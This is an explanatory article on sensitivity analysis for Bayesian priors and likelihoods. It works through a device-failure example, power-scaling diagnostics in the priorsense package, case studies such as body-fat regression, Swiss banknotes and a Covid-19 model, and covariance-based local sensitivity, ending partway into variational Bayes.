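# Prior and likelihood sensitivity analysis in Bayesian models

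## Priors, likelihoods and what it means for a conclusion to be sensitive

Bayesian statistics combines data with assumptions stated as probabilities to learn about an unknown quantity. One assumption is the prior, the probability distribution an analyst assigns to the quantity before seeing the data. Another is the likelihood, the probability the model gives to the observed data for each possible value of the quantity. The data alone don't determine either one, and competent analysts can choose differently. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies these assumptions within plausible limits and records how much the conclusion changes. This subject is also called robust Bayesian analysis, which James Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as "the study of the sensitivity of Bayesian answers to uncertain inputs".

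### Bayes' rule and threshold conclusions

Write θ for the unknown quantity and y for the data. Bayes' rule is then

p(θ | y) = p(θ) × p(y | θ) / p(y)

where p(θ) is the prior, p(y | θ) is the likelihood and the result, p(θ | y), is the posterior: the distribution of the unknown after the data. The denominator is the numerator summed over every value of θ, and it only makes the probabilities add up to one. The US drug regulator's draft guidance, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), uses the same terms, with the prior as the pre-study distribution and the posterior as the post-study one.

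People usually act on one summary of the posterior, called the quantity of interest, rather than on the whole distribution. It might be an average, an interval or a probability. Safety claims often use a threshold, such as "the failure rate is below 1% with 95% probability". This claim holds if and only if the posterior assigns at least 95% probability to failure rates below 1%.

### One hundred trials without a failure

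Suppose engineers put a device through 100 trials and it never fails. If the trials are independent and share one failure rate θ, the likelihood of n trials without a failure is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The Beta family, a set of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, is a convenient choice for the prior. Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution, under which all failure rates are equally plausible. Beta(1,999) has a mean failure rate of one in a thousand.

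The density of a Beta(1,b) prior is proportional to (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying it by the likelihood adds n to the exponent, so the posterior is Beta(1,b + n). The posterior probability that the failure rate is below 1% is therefore 1 − 0.99ᵇ⁺ⁿ. The table gives this probability for the two priors and for a pessimistic prior, Beta(200,800), which is concentrated around 20%.

| Prior | Before any trial | After 100 trials, no failures | After 10,000 trials, no failures |
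|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,999) | 0.99996 | 0.99998 | above 0.99999 |
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 0.01 | 0.64 | above 0.99999 |
| Beta(200,800) | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

After 100 trials, the claim passes easily under Beta(1,999) and fails under the uniform prior. The first column shows that under Beta(1,999) the claim had already passed before anyone ran a trial, so the 100 trials contributed almost nothing. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1,999) has exactly the same effect as adding 998 failure-free trials to the record. An analyst who starts from Beta(1,999) therefore needs earlier evidence about as strong as those 998 trials would be.

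Such evidence is sometimes available, as in the phase 3 trial of Rebyota, which the FDA approved in 2022 to prevent recurring *C. difficile* infection. According to the FDA, the trial's main analysis formally included data from an earlier phase 2 trial. Anyone who doubts a prior of this kind can at least examine the earlier trial, but a prior chosen because it is the software's default has no such evidence to examine.

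### What more data can and cannot fix

With 10,000 failure-free trials, the uniform prior and the Beta(1,999) prior give similar posteriors. This is because, up to a constant, the log posterior is the log prior plus one term for each observation. The prior's term stays fixed, while the data's contribution grows with every trial and eventually outweighs it.

Data eventually overcome most priors that leave the true rate possible, but this takes longer when the prior strongly favors other rates. Under Beta(200,800), the claim still fails after 10,000 clean trials, and it would take more than 20,000 to reach 95%. If a prior gives zero probability to every rate below 1%, no amount of data will change that, because zero times any likelihood is zero.

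As Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, the influence of the prior falls with sample size in ordinary models with a fixed number of parameters, but collecting more data generally does not correct a wrong likelihood. Under standard regularity conditions, the posterior from a correct likelihood approaches a narrow bell curve around the true value (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). If the likelihood is wrong, the posterior still narrows, but around the parameter value that brings the model closest to reality as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between distributions. Its width then no longer reflects how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another.

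Suppose the device's 10,000 trials were really 100 distinct test cases, each run 100 times, and the device always gives the same result on the same case, so the repeats add no information. The correct likelihood is then (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰, with θ now the share of cases on which the device fails, and under the uniform prior the probability is back at 0.64. An analyst who treats the 10,000 trials as independent gets near certainty, and would get even closer by rerunning the same cases. The error grows with the sample because the same mistake applies to every observation. *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a paper on choosing actions under model uncertainty, makes the same distinction between better parameter estimates reducing sensitivity to errors in the posterior, which they can do, and reducing sensitivity to errors in the likelihood,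 which they cannot.

### Local and global sensitivity

More than one prior may be reasonable for the same problem. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2018) gives three reasons: extracting a precise prior from experts may take too long, two practitioners may hold irreconcilable beliefs, or the model may have too many dimensions for anyone to express beliefs about it. The analyst then chooses an initial prior and likelihood, called the base model, and examines how the conclusions change under nearby alternatives.

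Global sensitivity is the range of the quantity of interest over a stated set of assumptions. For the 100 trials, as b in the Beta(1,b) prior goes from 1 to 999, the probability that the rate is below 1% rises from 0.64 to 0.99998. It crosses 0.95 near b = 199, so the claim requires a prior equivalent to about 198 earlier failure-free trials. This threshold is much more useful than the range alone, because an engineer can judge whether that much evidence exists.

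In most models the extremes over a set are hard or impossible to compute. An easier substitute is local sensitivity, the derivative of the quantity of interest with respect to an assumption. Giordano and colleagues use it as a linear approximation to the global answer, and the approximation is accurate only if the quantity changes almost linearly over the range considered. In the device example it is very inaccurate. At b = 999 the derivative is about 0.00000016 per unit of b. Extending that line to b = 1 gives a probability of 0.9998, but the true figure is 0.64. Someone who took Beta(1,999) as the base model and checked only small changes would find the conclusion stable.

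Giordano and colleagues also distinguish sensitivity, which is a number with an objective definition, from robustness, which is a judgement. To judge robustness, somebody has to decide how much variation in the prior is reasonable and how much change in the posterior is too much.

### Parameters and decisions

A parameter estimate can change considerably without changing what anyone should do. Researchers in Bangladesh asked households whose wells contained arsenic whether they would switch to a neighbour's well. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building and checking Bayesian models, compares two models of the answers. One predicted clearly better, and most of the difference came from 10 to 15 households that had very high arsenic levels and did not want to switch. The analysts did not pursue this further, because more elaborate models fitted better but did not change the recommended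 action.

A model can also be adequate for one question and dangerous for another. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a statistician who fits a normal curve to data from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. With a large sample, the estimate of the mean will be fine. But if the exponential distribution has mean 1, 1.8% of values exceed 4, while the fitted normal curve gives 0.13%. The statistician would wrongly conclude that the data meet a requirement that no more than 1% of values exceed 4. Watson and Holmes conclude that a wrong model matters only relative to a decision, and that analysts should measure its effects on that decision.

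Even when analysts consider the decision at stake, they need to state a cut-off before calling a conclusion stable. *bayprior* (2026), which describes software for building and checking priors in clinical trials, analyses a trial using a prior pooled from two experts. As the prior's settings vary, the average response rate ranges from 0.33 to 0.52, and the probability that the rate exceeds 30% ranges from 0.71 to 1. The paper concludes that fine details of the prior do not drive the conclusion. That may be right if the decision rule is lenient, but if the rule required a 95% probability that the rate exceeds 30%, the trial would meet it under only some of these priors.

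### Reusing posterior draws

The posterior in the device example has an exact formula. Posteriors in most real models don't, so analysts approximate them with a few thousand random draws, usually generated by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of simulation algorithms. In the device example, the share of draws below 0.01 would estimate the probability that the rate is below 1%.

Refitting a large model for every alternative prior can take days. Importance sampling avoids this by reweighting the draws already in hand. To go from an old prior to a new one, the analyst gives each draw θₛ the weight

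wₛ = new prior at θₛ / old prior at θₛ

and replaces plain averages with weighted ones. The likelihood is the same before and after, so it cancels. The same device serves for changes to the likelihood, and it is what makes power-scaling cheap, a method that strengthens or weakens the prior or the likelihood by raising it to a power.

Reweighting works only where there are draws to reweight. Under the uniform prior, about 36% of posterior draws after 100 trials lie above 1%. Reweighting to a Beta(1,999) prior gives each of them less than a twenty-thousandth of the weight of a draw at zero, so the estimate comes out close to the right answer. Reweighting in the opposite direction usually fails, because a draw from the posterior under the Beta(1,999) prior lands above 1% only about once in 63,000 times. A set of 4,000 draws will usually contain none, and no weighting can recover the missing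 36%. The estimated probability of a value below 1% is then exactly 1, when the correct value is 0.64.

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, deal with this by keeping the changes small and using a version of importance sampling that examines the largest weights and warns the user when they are too extreme for the results to be reliable. *Bayesian Workflow* adds that it is informative when the old draws cannot stand in for the new posterior, because this means the two posteriors are far apart.

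### A short history

Work on sensitivity to the prior goes back at least to a 1963 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Savage, which Kadane and Srinivasan count as the early work in this direction. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, reads that paper as defining a set of priors around a default one. The field was most active from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, and Berger was its central figure. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied priors that mix a base prior with a small share ε of another distribution, where ε represents the possible error in the base prior. Watson and Holmes attribute the later decline in interest mainly to MCMC and the flexible models it made possible, which eased the old worry that models were too restrictive. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian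 clay for robust decision bricks*, give the same explanation but concede that it may be "a wishful reinterpretation of the past", and suggest that interest may also have declined because the mathematics quickly became intractable. Interest revived with probabilistic programming languages such as Stan and PyMC, in which a user writes down a model and the software produces the draws. By the estimate that Kallioinen and colleagues cite, such tools had over a hundred thousand active users, many of them relying on default priors, while published studies seldom reported any sensitivity analysis. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) notes that reporting guidelines now routinely call for checks on the prior, and the FDA's draft guidance has a section on sensitivity analyses.

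### What to do about a sensitive conclusion

Statisticians agree much more about how to measure sensitivity than about what should follow from it. *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (Lavine, 1987) quotes Berger's demanding view from 1986 that an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and sampling model would give roughly the same answer. By that standard, the 100 trials support no good answer to the 1% question, and the analyst should report the range, 0.64 to 0.99998. The difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable. If Beta(200,800) counts as a reasonable prior, the range stretches from practically 0 to practically 1. Pericchi observes that the set of all distributions usually gives a range this wide.

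A natural reply is to narrow the set by eliciting a better prior from experts and earlier evidence. This is manageable for the device, since the only issue is whether the earlier evidence is worth 198 clean trials. It is harder in larger models. A full prior contains infinitely many probability statements, and Jewson considers it never feasible to elicit them all in the time a real problem allows. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors repeatedly until the diagnostic warnings disappear. They are surely right, because a prior chosen to pass the check gives no evidence about whether the original assumptions were sound.

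Others would revise the model. Jewson holds that if conclusions vary a lot across slightly different models, the analyst has to review the likelihood. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, go further and replace the likelihood with a loss function that limits the influence of outlying observations. They show that this replacement can make the posterior concentrate around the wrong value, and they supply a correction.

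The remaining option is to act on the worst case. In the oldest version, which Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, the decision maker picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Watson and Holmes object that this is extremely pessimistic because it ignores the evidence about which outcomes are plausible. Later versions take the worst case only over a class of priors (a stated set compatible with what is known) or over distributions within a fixed distance of the posterior. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) applies the second kind to decisions about networks. For the device, taking the uniform prior as the worst one allowed means acting on 0.64 and withholding approval until another 198 trials pass without a failure. This seems clearly the best course when trials are cheap, and it removes the need to argue about priors, but that argument is still necessary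 when each trial is very expensive or puts people at risk.

Robert and Rousseau point out a further weakness of drawing the set around the posterior. With a large data set the posterior is very concentrated, and the distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler distance of it are all nearly the same. The worst case then looks almost as good as the base case, even if the likelihood is badly wrong.

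## Strengthening and weakening the prior and the likelihood: body fat, banknotes and Covid-19 deaths

Power-scaling is a quick way to check whether a posterior depends heavily on the prior. The analyst raises the prior to a power α, leaves the likelihood unchanged and measures how far the posterior moves, then does the same with the likelihood. This requires neither a stated class of priors nor a second fit, so it works on almost any model that already has posterior draws. However, it can only strengthen or weaken each component, not change it in other ways. Kallioinen and colleagues proposed it as a routine check, and Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2026) describe *priorsense*, the R package that carries it out.

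### Raising a density to a power

When the analyst scales the prior, the new posterior is proportional to p(θ)^α × p(y | θ). Setting α = 1 gives the base model. Values above 1 concentrate the prior, and values below 1 flatten it. A normal prior stays normal with the same mean, but its standard deviation changes from σ to σ/√α. The Beta(1, b) prior from the device example becomes Beta(1, 1 + α(b − 1)).

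If the observations are independent, scaling the likelihood with α = 2 has the same effect as counting each observation twice, and α = 0.5 gives each one half its usual weight.

If the prior is normal(0, 2.5), where the second number is the standard deviation, and the likelihood has the shape of a normal(5, 1) curve, the posterior mean is the average of 0 and 5 weighted by the precision of each curve. Precision is one over the squared standard deviation, which is 0.16 for this prior and 1 for this likelihood, so the posterior mean is 5/1.16 = 4.31. Raising the prior to the power of 2 doubles its precision to 0.32, and the posterior mean falls to 5/1.32 = 3.79.

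| α | Posterior mean, prior raised to α | Posterior mean, likelihood raised to α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.63 | 3.79 |
| 1 | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| 2 | 3.79 | 4.63 |

The two columns mirror each other because the posterior mean depends only on the ratio of the two precisions. But doubling the likelihood's power cuts the posterior standard deviation from 0.93 to 0.68, while doubling the prior's power cuts it only to 0.87, because most of the precision comes from the data.

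### From draws to a diagnostic

For most models the analyst reweights existing draws, as in any importance sampling. For a scaled prior, the weight of a draw is

wₛ = p(θₛ)^(α − 1)

and for a scaled likelihood it is p(y | θₛ)^(α − 1). The analyst needs only the value of the log prior and the log likelihood at each draw, which the fitting software can store as it runs.

A few draws can have most of the total weight, which makes the averages erratic. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling deals with this by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replacing them with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted distribution. The fit also estimates k, which measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. The usual advice is not to trust the result if k is above roughly 0.7.

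The next step is to compare the base posterior with the reweighted one, one parameter at a time. Kallioinen and colleagues use the cumulative Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the two cumulative distribution functions (the probability of lying below each value), the priorsense manual by Kallioinen and colleagues defines the divergence as

CJS(P‖Q) = ∫ P log₂[P / ½(P + Q)] dθ + (1 / (2 ln 2)) ∫ (Q − P) dθ

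and the distance as the square root of CJS(P‖Q) + CJS(Q‖P). Dividing by its upper bound puts the distance between 0 and 1. Draws give the cumulative functions directly, so nobody has to estimate a smooth density first.

The diagnostic is the rate at which this distance grows, per doubling of α, as α moves away from 1. By default the software uses α = 0.99 and α = 1.01, and divides each distance by the change in log₂ α, which is about 0.014. The diagnostic therefore measures sensitivity to small changes in α, although it is expressed per doubling. Kallioinen and colleagues treat 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, this corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations, or the standard deviation changing by a factor of about 0.3, when α changes by a factor of two.

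In the normal example, the mean moves at a rate of 0.41 per doubling, or 0.44 posterior standard deviations, so the prior is over the threshold. If the data had centred on 1 instead of 5, with the same prior and the same precision, the rate would have been 0.09 standard deviations. The alert therefore depends on the distance between the prior and the data as well as on the strength of the prior.

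By the same rule of thumb, the alert starts when the data are centred about 3.4 units from zero. If the prior and the model are both exactly right, an estimate at least that far from zero turns up about one time in five, so an alert at 0.05 is a reason to check the prior but much too weak a reason to call it mistaken.

### Reading the two sensitivities together

A sensitive posterior can have several causes, and the likelihood's sensitivity helps to separate them.

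| Sensitive to the prior? | Sensitive to the likelihood? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The likelihood dominates |
| Yes | Yes | Prior-data conflict |
| Yes | No | Weak likelihood, or a very strong prior |

In a prior-data conflict, the prior and the likelihood support different values and neither dominates the posterior. Strengthening either one pulls the posterior towards it, as in the normal example. When the likelihood is weak, giving the data more weight barely changes the posterior because the data contain little information about that parameter.

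The device with 100 failure-free trials shows how a strong prior can produce the last row. Under the Beta(1,999) prior, the average failure rate after the trials is 1 in 1,100. Doubling the prior's power lowers it to about 1 in 2,100, while doubling the likelihood's power lowers it only to 1 in 1,200. The check therefore diagnoses a strong prior with a weak likelihood. This is the warning an engineer needs, because the claim had already passed before the first trial.

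The software gives no diagnosis when neither the prior nor the likelihood has any effect, so it can fail to flag a parameter that the data carry no information about. Suppose such a parameter has a flat prior between 0 and 1. A flat density raised to any power is still flat, so both sensitivities are zero.

A poor prior on one parameter can also trigger alerts for another. An example in priorsense's *getting started* guide fits a normal distribution to data with a mean of 9.84 and a standard deviation of 0.77. The prior on the mean is normal(0, 1), which is obviously too low, while the prior on the standard deviation is a reasonable half-normal with scale 2.5. The prior and likelihood sensitivities are 0.390 and 0.558 for the mean, and 0.288 and 0.527 for the standard deviation, so the software flags both parameters. The likely reason is that the bad prior pulls the estimated mean below the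 data, and the model then needs a larger standard deviation to account for the gap. The package scales all the priors together by default, but scaling them one at a time shows which prior is responsible.

The 2026 guide calls the alert a "potential prior-likelihood conflict", which is more careful than the older label. priorsense's *sensitivity diagnostic* page adds that an alert does not necessarily indicate a fault, because an analyst who deliberately chose an informative prior wants it to affect the posterior. An alert should concern analysts who gave their priors little thought.

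### Body fat: a prior on the wrong scale

Weighing a person under water is an accurate but cumbersome way to measure body fat. A well-known data set pairs such measurements with thirteen easier ones, including age, weight, height and the circumferences of various body parts. Kallioinen and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts body-fat percentage from all thirteen. They gave each coefficient a normal(0, 1) prior, which they meant to be weak.

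The estimates looked unremarkable, but the coefficient for wrist circumference had a prior sensitivity of 0.12, more than twice the threshold, and was also sensitive to the likelihood. This happened because the normal(0, 1) prior was wide enough for the abdomen's coefficient but restricted the wrist's. Each coefficient gives the change in body fat per centimetre. Wrists differ between people by only about a centimetre and abdomens by about ten, so the wrist needs a much larger coefficient to have a comparable effect.

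They then rescaled each prior using the spread of body fat and the spread of the corresponding measurement. The wrist estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 percentage points per centimetre, and the alert disappeared. If one ignores the other twelve coefficients, the original normal(0, 1) prior shrinks −1.86 to −1.45 when the estimate's standard error is about 0.53. In that case, the prior contributed a little over a fifth of the total precision, which is a lot for a prior meant to have little influence.

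The correction matters for estimating the association between wrist size and body fat, but it hardly affects predictions of body fat. With the other measurements held fixed, the estimated association is more than a quarter larger after the correction, though its sign is the same. For a person whose wrist is one centimetre from the average, the change in the coefficient moves the prediction by 0.4 percentage points, and changes in the other coefficients may offset part of that.

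This case comes close to adjusting priors until the alerts vanish, which the same paper warns against. The revision is defensible because the analysts found a mistake they could describe without mentioning the alert. They had intended a weak prior, but the units made it strong. If the normal(0, 1) prior had come from earlier studies of wrists, the same alert would have been evidence that those studies disagreed with the new data, and widening the prior would have hidden the disagreement. A small drawback of the rescaled prior is that it uses the spread of the data, so it is no longer set entirely before seeing them.

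### Banknotes: data that cannot limit a coefficient

The second diagnosis arises in a data set of 200 Swiss banknotes, half genuine and half counterfeit. Each note has six measurements: its length, the heights of its left and right edges, the widths of its bottom and top margins, and the diagonal of the printed image. Kallioinen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability that a note is counterfeit.

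The measurements separate the two groups completely, with some weighted sum putting every counterfeit on one side of a line and every genuine note on the other. This is ideal for sorting these notes but a serious problem for estimating the coefficients. Once a line separates the groups, multiplying all the coefficients by ten moves the predicted probability of the correct label closer to 1 for every note. The likelihood therefore keeps rising towards 1 as the coefficients grow, without ever reaching a maximum.

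Suppose, as a simplification, that there were only one measurement and that each of the 200 notes were exactly one unit from the dividing line. A slope of 10 gives the data a probability of 0.991. A slope of 20 gives more than 0.99999, and a slope of 1,000 gives practically the same. Setting α = 2 squares these probabilities, which lowers 0.991 to 0.982 and barely changes the others. The data rule out small slopes, but the likelihood is almost the same for all large ones, so only the prior keeps the slope finite.

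Power-scaling shows this pattern in the real data: the posterior responds to the prior and hardly at all to the likelihood. A wider prior, which worked for the wrist, would not help here because the coefficients would grow with it. More notes of the same kind would not help much either, as long as the groups stay separate. An analyst can either justify the prior on other grounds or stop interpreting the size of the coefficients. The classification of a typical note is reliable either way, but the stated confidence about an unusual note close to the line is not, because it depends directly on how steep the slope is.

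### A motorcycle crash: sensitive parameters, stable predictions

Another classic data set records the acceleration of a test dummy's head during a simulated motorcycle crash. The readings are nearly constant at first, then swing widely, and their scatter changes over time. Kallioinen and colleagues modelled them with Gaussian processes, which are priors over curves. A length scale determines how quickly a curve can bend, and an amplitude how far it can move from its average.

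In this model, some of those parameters remain sensitive to the prior, although the predicted accelerations are not. A curve with a large amplitude and a long length scale can pass through the readings in much the same way as one with a smaller amplitude and a shorter length scale. The data therefore determine the curve well but the individual parameters poorly, so the choice between parameter values that give nearly the same predictions depends on the prior.

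Researchers studying helmets don't need to know the length scale, so its prior doesn't merit days of work. The priorsense documentation therefore recommends that users of complex models check parameters with a clear meaning, or quantities derived from them, instead of every parameter. Given a function that computes predictions from the fitted model, the package can run the same diagnostic on those predictions.

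A finding that predictions are stable applies only where the analyst has checked them. Between closely spaced readings, the data constrain the curve. Well beyond the last reading, a Gaussian process returns to its prior, so the amplitude sets the width of the prediction interval even though it made no difference inside the data. A safety conclusion about conditions outside the tested range would need its own check.

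### Covid-19 deaths: a conflict within a fixed structure

The largest case is the Imperial College model of the first wave of Covid-19 in Europe, described in *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020). The model uses daily deaths to estimate infections, and infections to estimate the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Each country has its own initial R, drawn from a normal distribution shared by all countries. The standard deviation of that distribution, which measures how much the initial values differ between countries, also has a prior. A prior on a parameter of another prior is called a hyperprior.

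When Kallioinen and colleagues power-scaled the priors, they found a conflict between this hyperprior and the data from Germany. A hyperprior that favours small differences pulls each country's initial R towards the common mean, most strongly for countries far from it. The check is useful here because the model is slow to fit and it is hard to guess which of its many priors will conflict with a single country's death data.

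The more controversial assumptions were in the model's structure. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2020) describes the model as holding R constant between government interventions and letting it change only in a step when a new one begins. When that analysis let R vary continuously, the UK results became consistent with infections already falling before the lockdown.

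Power-scaling could not have produced that result, because R moves in steps at every value of α. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.5, for example, only halves the weight given to the deaths. According to *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* (2020), Flaxman and colleagues did test their assumptions by varying the generation interval, leaving out one country at a time and fitting R with a more flexible model. That paper found that such checks were uncommon and that many comparable studies mentioned no sensitivity analysis.

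### Larger changes, and the software in 2026

Changing α by 1% shows whether the posterior moves, but not whether a decision would change. To check the decision, an analyst can vary α over a wide range and track the quantity of interest. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) proposes doing this for interim decisions in trials by lowering α from 1 (the full prior) to 0 (a flat prior) and plotting the probability on which the decision is based.

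The device example shows the value of such a sweep and the limits of reweighting. Starting from Beta(1,999) after 100 clean trials, the exact probability that the failure rate is below 1% changes as follows.

| α on the prior | Probability that the rate is below 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99998 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 |
| 0.2 | 0.951 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.64 |

The claim fails its 95% requirement once the prior has lost slightly more than four-fifths of its strength, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 198 clean trials.

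Estimates from reweighted draws, unlike those from the exact formula, get less reliable as α falls. The clinical-trial paper recommends reporting the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative. At α = 0.5, 4,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 1,200. In this example, the tail measure k is exactly 998(1 − α)/1099. It is 0.45 at α = 0.5 and 0.73 at α = 0.2, so the estimate becomes unreliable just before the claim fails. A high k is a reason to refit the model at that α, which rarely takes too much computation for one or two values.

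adjustr, a package by Cory McCartan, lets users name their own alternatives, such as a different family of priors, and reweights the draws accordingly. This covers changes that no power of the base prior can produce, and the reweighting is correspondingly harder. The demonstration in adjustr's *Stan Model Adjustments and Sensitivity Analyses using Importance Sampling* uses a standard example about coaching in eight schools. It replaces a normal prior with Student t distributions, which have heavier tails, in ten versions from very heavy to nearly normal. The values of k run from 1.03 down to 0.72. All ten are above 0.7, even the one closest to the original, so a user should refit before relying on any of them.

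Kallioinen and colleagues published version 1.4.0 of priorsense on 30 September 2026. The package works with Stan, brms, JAGS and NIMBLE, four common tools for fitting Bayesian models, and with draws from other software if the user supplies the log prior and log likelihood. Users have downloaded it tens of thousands of times. ArviZ, a Python library for examining Bayesian models, has a version of the same diagnostic. The adjustr package first appeared on CRAN, R's main package archive, on 29 May 2026, according to R-universe (2026).

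All of these need a fitted model. *bayprior* can check for conflict earlier, after the analyst has specified a prior but before fitting a model. It can do this only for conjugate priors, such as the Beta priors for the device, because they give a posterior with an exact formula.

### What power-scaling leaves unchanged

Raising a normal prior to a power α can widen or narrow it but doesn't move its centre. In the normal example, the prior is centred on 0 and the data on 5, so the posterior mean stays between 0 and 5 whatever the value of α. If a second expert centred the prior on 10, with the same width, the posterior mean would be 5.69. When experts disagree about where to centre the prior, the analyst has to try the other location directly.

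Strengthening or weakening a flat prior does not change it. An engineer who analyses the 100 trials with a uniform prior will therefore find a prior sensitivity of exactly zero, even though replacing that prior with Beta(1,999) raises the probability from 0.64 to 0.99998. It would be wrong to report the zero as evidence that the choice of prior made no difference, and this is a real risk because many programs use flat priors by default.

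Values with zero prior density also have zero density after scaling, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. If an analyst's prior rules out failure rates above 5%, every scaled version of that prior does too.

Models with several levels need more care. Suppose J groups have effects drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, and τ has a hyperprior. Raising the normal density for one group to a power α > 1 narrows it, as intended, but also leaves behind a factor of τ^(1 − α). With J groups the factor is τ^(J(1 − α)). For ten groups and α = 2 this is 1/τ¹⁰, which unintentionally pushes τ very strongly towards zero. Kallioinen and colleagues therefore advise scaling only the top-level priors, here the hyperprior on τ, and leaving the distribution of the group effects as part of the model.

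*Hierarchical Temporal Point Process Modeling of Aggressive Behavior Onset* (2025) studied young psychiatric inpatients with autism. Its main quantity is the branching factor, roughly the number of further aggressive episodes that one episode sets off. The sensitivity analysis scaled the hyperpriors but not the priors for individual observation sessions, because the session parameters were not of primary interest. The average branching factor had a prior sensitivity of 0.001 and a likelihood sensitivity of 0.385. It was also stable in a preliminary run that included the session priors, which makes leaving them out easier to accept.

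For safety claims, the most serious gap in power-scaling concerns the likelihood. The 10,000 device trials described earlier were really 100 test cases, each run 100 times. The correct likelihood, (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰, is the mistaken one, (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, raised to the power 0.01. Power-scaling could therefore give the right answer, but only if the analyst knew to look at α = 0.01. At α = 0.5, the probability that the failure rate is below 1% is still above 0.99999. With a uniform prior, the diagnosis is that the likelihood dominates, and the software raises no alert. An analyst has to know how the tests were run to tell that the 10,000 results should count as 100.

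## Derivatives of posterior averages: the microcredit trials

An analyst can use the draws from one fit to compute the local sensitivity of a posterior average to any single setting of the prior, such as its mean or precision. This covers shifts in the prior's centre, which power-scaling can't make. The same calculation works for the weight given to each observation. Researchers used it to find that the sign of an estimate based on 16,561 households in Mexico depended on a single household.

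### The covariance identity

Let a be a setting of the prior and g(θ) the quantity of interest. The posterior average of g is

E[g] = ∫ g(θ) p(θ | a) p(y | θ) dθ / ∫ p(θ | a) p(y | θ) dθ

Write s(θ) for the derivative of log p(θ | a) with respect to a. The derivative of a density is the density times the derivative of its logarithm, so differentiating the numerator puts an extra factor s(θ) inside the integral, and the same happens in the denominator. The quotient rule then gives

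dE[g]/da = E[g s] − E[g] E[s] = Cov(g, s)

with all averages taken over the posterior. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the values of θ with a high g are also the ones that the prior favours more as a increases, the average of g goes up.

The derivation requires only that we can differentiate inside the integral. Versions of the identity go back to at least 1986, according to Giordano and colleagues in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*. In the 1990s Paul Gustafson developed such derivatives into a general method for measuring local sensitivity, and in *Aspects of Bayesian Robustness in Hierarchical Models* (1996) he applied it to each level of a hierarchical prior. Power-scaling the prior is the special case in which a is the power α and s is the log prior.

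Estimating a normal mean with known variance gives an exact answer to compare against. If the prior is normal with mean m and precision λ, and the sample mean ȳ has precision q, then the posterior has mean M = (λm + qȳ)/(λ + q) and variance V = 1/(λ + q).

Differentiating M directly with respect to the prior mean gives dM/dm = λ/(λ + q). The identity gives the same value, since s = λ(θ − m) and its covariance with θ is λV. For the prior precision, s is −(θ − m)²/2 plus a constant, and its covariance with θ is −V(M − m), which also matches direct differentiation.

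In the earlier example, the prior had mean 0 and precision 0.16, and the data were centred on 5 with precision 1. The derivative of the posterior mean M with respect to the prior mean m is 0.138, so moving m from 0 to 10 should raise M by 1.38, from 4.31 to 5.69. This prediction is exact because M is a linear function of m.

The posterior mean is a nonlinear function of the precision λ. Its derivative at the starting value of λ is −3.72. Linear extrapolation from that point gives a posterior mean of 3.72 when the precision doubles, compared with a true value of 3.79. At a precision of 1.32, the extrapolation gives 0, but the true posterior mean is 2.16.

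### How noisy the estimate is

To estimate the derivative, the analyst computes g and s at every posterior draw and takes their sample covariance. Giordano and colleagues show that this is equivalent to differentiating the importance weights.

The estimate of −3.72 has a standard error of about 0.09 with 4,000 independent draws and about 0.54 with 100. MCMC draws are usually correlated, so they carry less information than the same number of independent draws. Weak sensitivities are harder to estimate because the true covariance is smaller while the noise stays roughly the same size.

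Derivatives are even harder to estimate for threshold claims. For the device, g is 1 when a draw lies below 1% and 0 otherwise. Under the Beta(1,999) prior, 4,000 draws usually include none above 1%. The estimated derivative and its estimated standard error are then both exactly zero because g never varies, and to the analyst this looks like a precise finding of no sensitivity.

### Linear response in variational Bayes

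Variational Bayes replaces sampling with optimisation. It searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler divergence. A common choice is the mean-field family, which treats the parameters, or blocks of them, as independent. The mean-field approximation is fast and often gives good posterior averages, but its covariances are wrong.

Suppose two parameters have a joint normal posterior with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The mean-field fit gets both averages right, but it gives each parameter a variance of 0.19 and sets their covariance to 0. With those numbers, the covariance identity would wrongly imply that the prior on one parameter has no effect on the other.

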